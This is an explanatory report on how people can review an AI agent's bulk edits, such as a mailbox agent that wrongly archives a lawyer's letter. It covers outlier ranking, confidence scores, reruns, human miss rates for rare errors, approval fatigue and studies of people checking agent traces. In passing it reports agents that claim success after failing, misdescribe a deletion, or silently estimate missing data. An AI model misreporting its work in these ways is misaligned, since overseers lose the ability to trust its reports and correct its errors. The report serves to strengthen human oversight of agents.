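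### Outlier finding

The method comes from text editing. *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions* (Miller and Myers, 2001) describes an editor in which the user marks a set of similar passages, called records, and edits one of them. The editor makes the equivalent edit in all the others at the same time, so it has to guess which part of each record corresponds to the user's selection. The user may not notice a wrong guess in a record they aren't looking at.

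*Outlier finding* (2001), by the same researchers, addresses this problem, and Marshall outlines the method in her thesis. As in her find-and-replace editor, the program lists the features of each match, such as bold type or capitalization, and groups matches with identical features. It then finds the median match, which has the majority's value for every yes/no feature, and ranks the groups by their distance from it, farthest first.

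If each feature also has a weight, the distance of an edit x from the median m is:

d(x) = √(Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the edit has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, mᵢ is the value most edits have for that feature, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. The squared difference is 1 when the edit differs from the majority and 0 when it matches, so the program adds up the weights of the features that differ and takes the square root.

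Some edits will rank highest even when all of them are correct, so software should highlight outliers only when a few items are far from the rest. For example, it could highlight every edit that is more than half as far from the median as the farthest one, but only if fewer than ten edits qualify. For the fees, this rule would highlight only account 417, because its fee rose by 50%, which is 45 percentage points from the median, and all the other accounts are at the median.

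The method assumes that most edits are correct, because the majority defines what is normal. It also assumes that wrong edits differ from correct ones in some feature the program records.

### A ranking for the archived mail

Suppose all four mail strays happen in one run, so the agent makes 4,001 edits and archives 2,600 messages. The deletion and the "Personal" label are easy to rank because each is the only edit of its kind, so any weighting that strongly favours rare features will put them at the top.

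To rank the lawyer's letter, the program can compare it with the other archived messages. One simple way to set a feature's weight is to divide the number of archived messages by the number that have the feature. With invented counts, this gives:

| Feature | Archived messages with it | Weight | Does the letter have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 2,000 words | 130 | 20 | no |
| Arrived at a weekend | 260 | 10 | no |
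| Has an attachment | 520 | 5 | yes |
| Owner has replied to this sender | 20 | 130 | yes |

The median message has none of these features. Suppose the program uses only the first three, and that they occur independently. The letter's distance from the median is then √5, or about 2.2. The 377 messages that are long or arrived on a weekend are all farther away, and about 445 messages, including the letter, are tied at √5. The letter ranks somewhere between 378th and 822nd, so the owner would have to read for about 50 minutes on average to reach it.

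Adding the fourth feature raises the letter's distance to √135, or about 11.6. Messages from senders the owner has never replied to can't be farther away than √35, or about 5.9. The letter is therefore in the first 20 lines, which take less than two minutes to read. The missing unsubscribe link would help too, since only 53 archived messages lack one. Without a feature of this kind, better mathematics won't move the letter up.

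The highlighting rule suggested for the fees would fail here. All 20 messages from people the owner has replied to are far from the median, and because 20 is over the limit of ten, the program would highlight nothing. Raising the limit to 25 would highlight the letter along with 19 newsletters.

Comparing the letter with all 4,001 edits would also lower its rank, because people often reply to their suppliers. If the owner has replied to the senders of 980 of the labelled messages, then 1,000 edits have this feature and the feature's weight falls from 130 to 4. The program should therefore rank each kind of edit separately.

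### Repeated mistakes look normal

Suppose the agent also archives 300 messages from a supplier to whom the owner often replies. Of the 2,900 messages this task has now archived, 320 are from senders the owner has replied to, so the weight of that feature drops to about 9. As a result, a supplier message with no other unusual feature is closer to the median than a newsletter that arrived on a Saturday.

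The 300 mistakes also push the lawyer's letter from the first 20 lines to around 250th place, because senders the owner replies to are no longer rare. Statisticians call this masking. If an agent made the same mistake in more than half of its edits, the mistake would become the median and the correct edits would be the outliers.

Ranking unusual edits is therefore a poor way to detect a misunderstood instruction. A list of the largest groups of edits would show the 300 messages from one supplier on a single line.

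One partial remedy is to calculate what is normal from earlier tasks that the owner has checked. If the owner had replied to the senders of fewer than 1% of the messages archived in those tasks, all 300 supplier messages would stand out. This works only if the new task is similar to the old ones.

### Choosing records for the user to examine

A series of studies on data cleaning describes software that recommends particular records for the user to review. It uses programming by example, in which the user types a few correct results and the software writes a program that produces the rest.

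Wu (2015), in *Iteratively Learning Data Transformation Programs from Examples*, describes a table with one column containing all the dimensions of each artwork. The user wants the widths in a separate column and types "9.375" for the first artwork. The software writes a program from this example and applies it to the other rows. The fourth row lists widths for both the painting and its frame, and the program's result for that row is wrong. The user corrects the result to "19.5", the width of the frame, and the software writes a new program.

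The user has to find the fourth row before they can correct it. Wu notes that real tables often have thousands of rows and that people tend to be overconfident about the results, especially with large data sets.

*Minimizing user effort in transforming data by example* (Wu, Szekely and Knoblock, 2014) describes a method that colour-codes the results and recommends records for which the user should provide examples. The paper reports that, in simulations and a user study, the method significantly reduced user effort and produced correct programs more often. Because the method does both, this result doesn't show how much the choice of records contributed.

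The difficulty with any fixed way of spotting wrong records is that it may suit one table and fail on another. Wu and Knoblock (2016), in *Maximizing correctness with minimal user effort to learn data transformations*, therefore use past transformations to train a meta-classifier, a program that combines the verdicts of several simpler ones. In Wu's thesis, the simpler classifiers look at three things:

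- distance between records, as in outlier finding
- agreement between programs
- ambiguity in the format

The software looks separately for records that cause an error when the program runs. It then sorts the suspicious records, and the user can correct a record or confirm it is right. Both responses improve later recommendations.

Confirmations would help with the 19 newsletters that rank alongside the lawyer's letter. If ten are from the same shop, the owner could confirm one or two and the program could move the rest down. But the program shouldn't apply a confirmation too broadly. If the lawyer's firm also sends a newsletter from the same address, confirming that newsletter could move the letter down too.

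Wu's software also requires users to examine a minimum set of records, so that overconfident users can't skip the check. In the thesis's evaluation, people using the complete system took less time and got more correct results than people using the alternatives. But the system also wrote its programs in a new way, so the recommendations may not account for all of the improvement.

Finding one bad record also helped more in these tasks than it would in the mail example. Correcting the fourth artwork gives the software a new program that can fix every row with the same layout. If an agent judges each message separately, moving the lawyer's letter back to the inbox fixes only that letter.

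### Harm and ease of undoing

Chai, Cao and colleagues point out that statistically rare items aren't necessarily the ones that matter for a task such as detecting fraud, so they have people help identify the outliers that do. The same problem arises in a mailbox, where a 3,000-word newsletter is unusual among archived messages but harmless.

Tied scores are another problem. *Outlier Ranking for Large-Scale Public Health Data* describes experts who check health data every day for errors and disease outbreaks. Standard methods give thousands of outliers the same maximum score, but the experts have time to examine only a few. The paper proposes a second algorithm just to rank the outliers.

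For bulk edits, the program could rank by expected harm:

expected harm = chance that the edit is wrong × harm if nobody corrects it

The figures below are invented, and they assume that the program treats any deletion as potentially serious.

| Edit | Chance that it is wrong | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted message | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| Archived message, owner has replied to sender | 5% | 500 | 25 |
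| Message labelled "Personal" | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Any other archived message | 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 |

The deletion is listed first, followed by the 20 messages from people the owner replies to, and then the "Personal" label on line 22. Without the harm column, the label would tie for first. The program should rate harm by the action and the sender, because the agent's description could repeat its mistake. If the agent deletes the lawyer's letter and reports that it deleted a newsletter, a program that relies on the report will rate the deletion as harmless.

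Ranking edits by harm can't replace ranking them by how unusual they are, though. If edits were ranked by the size of the fee increase, a mistaken rise from 200 to 300 would come after every correct increase on an old fee above 2,000.

A wrong edit does more harm if it is hard to undo. An owner can easily move a message out of the archive, but can't take back an email that the agent has sent to a customer. Owners can undo some edits only for a limited time. A mail service, for example, may empty its trash after a month. The software could sort edits by the time left to undo them, so the owner sees the urgent ones first.

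Putting irreversible edits at the top shouldn't add many lines in a task like tidying an inbox, since unwanted irreversible effects were rare in Lia and Dipta's tests. But if the task is to send 4,000 emails, every edit is irreversible, so irreversibility can't be used to rank them.

An archived letter is easy to restore, but only if somebody knows it's missing. If it's from a lawyer who needs a reply by Friday, the owner may find it too late. A program that puts every reversible edit at the bottom of the list would make this one easy to miss.

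### The model's stated confidence

The software can also have the model rate its confidence in each edit, then list the edits with the lowest ratings first. General overconfidence doesn't matter for this ranking. If the model gives 99% for every newsletter and 97% for the lawyer's letter, the letter comes first, even though 97% is far too high.

What matters is how often a wrong edit gets a lower number than a correct one. Statisticians measure this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong edit ranks ahead of a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than shuffling the list. The AUC also gives the number of correct edits that the owner can expect to read before reaching the letter:

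correct edits ahead of the stray = (1 − AUC) × number of correct edits

| AUC | Correct archived messages ahead of the letter | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,300 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 0.9 | about 260 | 22 minutes |
| 0.99 | about 26 | 2 minutes |

At an AUC of 0.9, which would be respectable in many fields, the owner still has 260 newsletters to read. The same calculation applies to any ranking, whether it uses confidence, distance or expected harm.

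An agent's stated confidence may not do this well, since agents in Lia and Dipta's tests usually claimed success when they had failed. Those claims were about whole tasks, and a model might judge single messages better. But confidence is most useful for finding edits the agent hesitated over. If it archived the letter because the law firm's logo and layout looked like a newsletter's, it may have been as confident about the letter as about any newsletter.

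The model may also use only a few round numbers as scores. If it gives 2,000 messages, including the letter, the same score of 95%, the program needs another feature to rank them.

### Disagreement between two runs

The software can run the agent again on a copy of the original mailbox, instead of asking it how sure it is, and list the messages that the two runs treated differently. This is similar to the agreement between programs in Wu's thesis. The second run only has to record its decisions, so it can't do any damage, but it roughly doubles the computation the task needs.

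Let q be the chance that the agent archives the lawyer's letter in any one run. Given that it did so in the real run, the chance that at least one of m independent reruns disagrees is:

1 − q^m

| Chance of archiving the letter in each run (q) | Flagged by one rerun | Flagged by five reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% |

Reruns help find random mistakes but often miss those the agent makes consistently. They also produce false alarms. If the agent has a 1% chance of leaving a newsletter in the inbox, one rerun flags about 26 correctly archived newsletters, and five reruns together flag about 127.

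Using a different model for the second run could help catch mistakes that the first model makes consistently, as long as the second model doesn't make them too. In the credit-agent study described earlier, several models were wrong about the same criteria, which suggests that models sometimes share mistakes.

Unlike ranking the change list, comparing runs can also reveal a missed record. If the second run labels the supplier message that the first run left unlabeled, the message appears among the disagreements. This works only if the software saves a decision for each of the 5,000 messages, including decisions to do nothing.

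An owner can test whether reruns are worth the cost on an old task whose mistakes they already know. If the reruns repeat most of those mistakes, the money would be better spent on something else.

### Combining the rankings

Software that produces several rankings has to combine them, and averaging them can push the letter far down the list again. Suppose the letter is fifth in a ranking by how often the owner replies to the sender, but around 1,300th in each of the rankings by length, confidence and disagreement. Its average position is about 976th, so a newsletter that is 900th in all four would come ahead of it.

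Taking the top ten edits from each ranking is safer. This gives at most 40 lines, which take just over three minutes to read, and the letter needs to stand out in only one ranking to be included. It also produces more false alarms, since each ranking contributes ten edits even if they are all correct. A trained meta-classifier like Wu and Knoblock's could learn which rankings are reliable, but it needs past tasks with known mistakes, and the owner of a single mailbox may have very few.

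Each line should also give the reason for its position. Some people in Miller and Marshall's early trials were confused by a bar that showed how typical each group was, so a score such as "11.6" is unlikely to mean much to the owner. A reason such as "Archived, although you have replied to this sender" is clearer. If the sender and subject appear beside it, the owner can probably decide without opening the message.

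## How well people spot a rare error in a long review

Even if a ranking puts the lawyer's letter in the first 20 lines, the owner can look straight at that line without noticing the error. None of the experiments below asked people to find one wrong edit among thousands, so the best estimates of how often this happens come from related tasks: searching pictures for rare objects, approving an agent's commands and checking an agent's answers.

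### Searching pictures for rare objects

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity itself makes people miss more. Twelve people looked at cluttered pictures of overlapping objects and decided whether each one contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. The miss rate was 30% when each person saw 2,000 pictures and only 1% contained a tool. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of items that contain a target.

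The miss rate was even higher in some other tests. Over 4,000 trials at 1% prevalence, it was 41%. When some kinds of target were more common than others, people missed 11% of the common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. A reader who keeps finding one kind of mistake may still overlook a rarer kind.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. One stray edit in 4,000 is a rate of 0.025%, a sixth of that 0.15% threshold.

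Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half of the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

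The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* didn't find it, even in novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. A line that reads "deleted" may also be easy to spot, even when deletions are rare. The lawyer's letter is harder to spot because it is listed among newsletters with the same action beside it.

### Why people miss rare targets

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people often see the rare target but answer too quickly. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 pictures for tools. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

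| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without corrections, the results closely matched those of Wolfe and colleagues. With corrections, the difference between the three rows was no longer significant. People used the key almost entirely to fix misses. They answered about a quarter of a second faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit, apparently because they had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no tool".

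Slips of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because Evans and colleagues found the effect in radiology too. Radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff had not expected hasty answers to cause many misses there.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine whether people miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from other items or because they demand more evidence before reporting them. People's ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably with how rare the targets were, but the amount of evidence they demanded shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. For the owner of a mailbox, this would mean noticing that a sender is a little odd for a newsletter but letting it pass because the previous thousand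 rows were fine.

Caruso and colleagues also give two reasons to think laboratory figures are too high. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, and a mailbox owner gets no such feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. On the other hand, most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, so the results are weak evidence about how well people spot one stray in 4,000.

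Boredom matters too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer's attention could easily wander during five and a half hours of newsletters.

### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe found that splitting each display in half didn't help, so dividing the change list into shorter pages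 may not help much.

Adding a second reader to catch missed errors has had mixed results. If two readers each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss only 9% of them. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of targets tend to make the same mistakes. Two readers would then both miss somewhere between 9% and 30% of errors.

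Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success with planted targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their study, 102 students looked for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them similar to an L. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays with a T and revealed the answer after each of these. The other students got a burst of extra displays in the middle instead. Both methods helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

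Airports already add images of weapons to the scans of travellers' bags that screeners check. Software could likewise add 20 made-up errors to a change list, such as a bank's letter sent to the archive, and reveal each one after the owner has passed it. This would also measure how carefully the owner is reading. An owner who catches only 12 of the 20 probably misses about 40% of similar real errors.

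However, the planted rows have to resemble the real mistake. When Becker and colleagues had people search for either a T or an O, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Planted bank letters might help an owner spot the lawyer's letter but not a wrong label. The method may also be no better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people check the scans.

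Changing the question looks more promising for short lists. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but people had to pick something even when there was no target. Airport screeners using this method would have to stop every passenger, but a mailbox owner would only have to open one harmless newsletter. Software could therefore ask the owner which of 20 rows looks most like a mistake.

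In a follow-up experiment, the effect returned when people had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. An owner should find that decision easier, because they can open the message and read it instead of looking at the same row again.

### From pictures to rows

Reading a change list is much like these searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that scans, unlike the brief signals in older studies of attention, stay on the screen until the viewer moves on. Rows in a list also stay put. The pace is similar too. The mail example assumes five seconds a row, while participants in Fleck and Mitroff's study averaged less than three seconds a picture and airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag.

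Prevalence also affects side-by-side comparisons, which are closer to checking an old value against a new one. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when targets and non-targets were equally frequent. Forensic science trainees did no better than novices. Neither miss rate covers very rare targets.

Unlike people in the laboratory, the owner can scroll back and doesn't have to press a key for every row, so there are fewer slips to correct. These differences should help. But people in the laboratory know they are looking for a tool or a T, while the owner doesn't know whether to look for a deletion, a label or a sender, and has to understand each row instead of recognising a shape.

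*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. According to the paper, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. But doctors can notice a gap in a message because they know what it should contain, whereas a record missed by a bulk edit leaves no visible gap in the change list.

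### Approving one request after another

Users can stop paying close attention when software asks them to approve each edit before making it, though this seems safer than asking them to read a list afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approval fatigue among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which has traditionally asked before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

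The share of harmful commands people refuse is a better measure of their care than the share of all commands they approve, because if 97% of commands are harmless, approving that 97% is correct. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

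The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain this decline, though the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue can't explain why testers refused so few dangerous commands early on. Most of them probably weren't reading the requests closely even then.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automatic check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. People guarding their own files may be more careful, although a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the requests switched off.

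Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because they caught a mistake. Still, the difference supports asking the owner to approve the rule for a bulk edit once, instead of approving each edit.

### Three studies of checking an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The agent displays a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots with summaries in between. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

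In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online cart, five of ten when listing a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve when comparing annual aquarium passes with daily tickets.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked wrong.

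The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements. The checklist also included any assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Right about incorrect answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
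|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Linked summary | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An agent could also follow reasonable steps like "search the inbox, identify newsletters, archive them" and still archive the lawyer's letter.

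In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
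|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught wrong answers faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident about it.

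All of these differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The range of plausible values for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also do the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Users of PISTA, the spreadsheet agent, similarly explained the agent's work better but found only slightly more problems.

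Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own trace, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. In a summary of a bulk edit, "No messages deleted" should get a tick only if a program has confirmed it by checking the mailbox.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. In the mail example, the list might include "treated every message with a company logo as a newsletter", which an owner could object to without reading any rows.

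Participants in the third study accepted 46% of the wrong answers even though half of all the answers were wrong, so rarity can't explain those misses. When half of Wolfe and colleagues' pictures contained a tool, people missed only 7% of the tools. Judging whether an agent did the right thing seems to be much harder than finding a tool in a picture, so miss rates from visual search may understate how often people miss errors in edits that take some thought to judge.

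### Reading 4,000 rows or 20

At five seconds a row, the full change list in the mail example takes 5 hours 33 minutes to read, while 20 flagged rows take 1 minute 40 seconds. The full list takes 3 hours 20 minutes at three seconds a row and more than 11 hours at ten.

If the lawyer's letter is the only stray, a reviewer checking the full list might have a 30% chance of missing it, the miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues measured at 1% prevalence. A more pessimistic estimate is 73%, the miss rate for the rarest items in the game. If the 20 flagged rows include the letter, prevalence among them is 5%. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 19% of targets at 10% prevalence and 31% at 2%, so 25% is a fair guess for the miss rate at 5%.

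| What the owner reads | Time | Letter is included | Owner sees it if included | Letter noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, 30% miss rate | 5 h 33 min | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Full list, 73% miss rate | 5 h 33 min | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| 20 flagged rows, good ranking | 1 min 40 s | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 20 flagged rows, mediocre ranking | 1 min 40 s | 50% | 75% | 38% |
| 20 random rows | 1 min 40 s | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |

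The good ranking considers whether the owner has ever replied to the sender, and it put the letter in the first 20 lines. If the miss rate for the full list is 30%, flagged rows give a better chance of finding the letter than the full list does when they include it at least 93% of the time. If the miss rate is 73%, they only need to include it 36% of the time.

These miss rates all come from people searching pictures, and nobody in Fleck and Mitroff's study searched for much longer than 80 minutes. A reader's attention would probably fade further over five and a half hours, which favours the short list. A reason beside each flagged row should help too. But if the owner needs to open a message to recognise the mistake, they will miss more mistakes with either list than the table suggests.

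Whether reading is worth the time also depends on the consequences of a missed error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers instead of people, compares the time spent checking with the time lost to a missed error. If checking a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This assumes that checking always catches the error, so for human readers the benefit has to be multiplied by the chance that they notice it.

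Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent archived an important letter, and that overlooking it would create 20 hours of work for the owner. Someone who reads the full list has a 70% chance of noticing the letter, so reading the list saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4 hours but takes more than five. To save as much time as it takes, overlooking the letter would have to create about 79 hours of work. Reading only the 20 flagged rows takes less than two minutes and saves an average of 1.5 hours with the good ranking or 45 minutes with the mediocre one.

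The short list will probably work less well if the owner uses it every week. If only one task in ten contains a stray, the owner sees one stray in every 200 flagged rows, or 0.5% rather than 5%. After nine weeks of harmless flags, they may treat the tenth list much as Claude Code's users treat permission requests. Software could delay this by showing no list when nothing stands out, or by occasionally planting a row the owner should catch.
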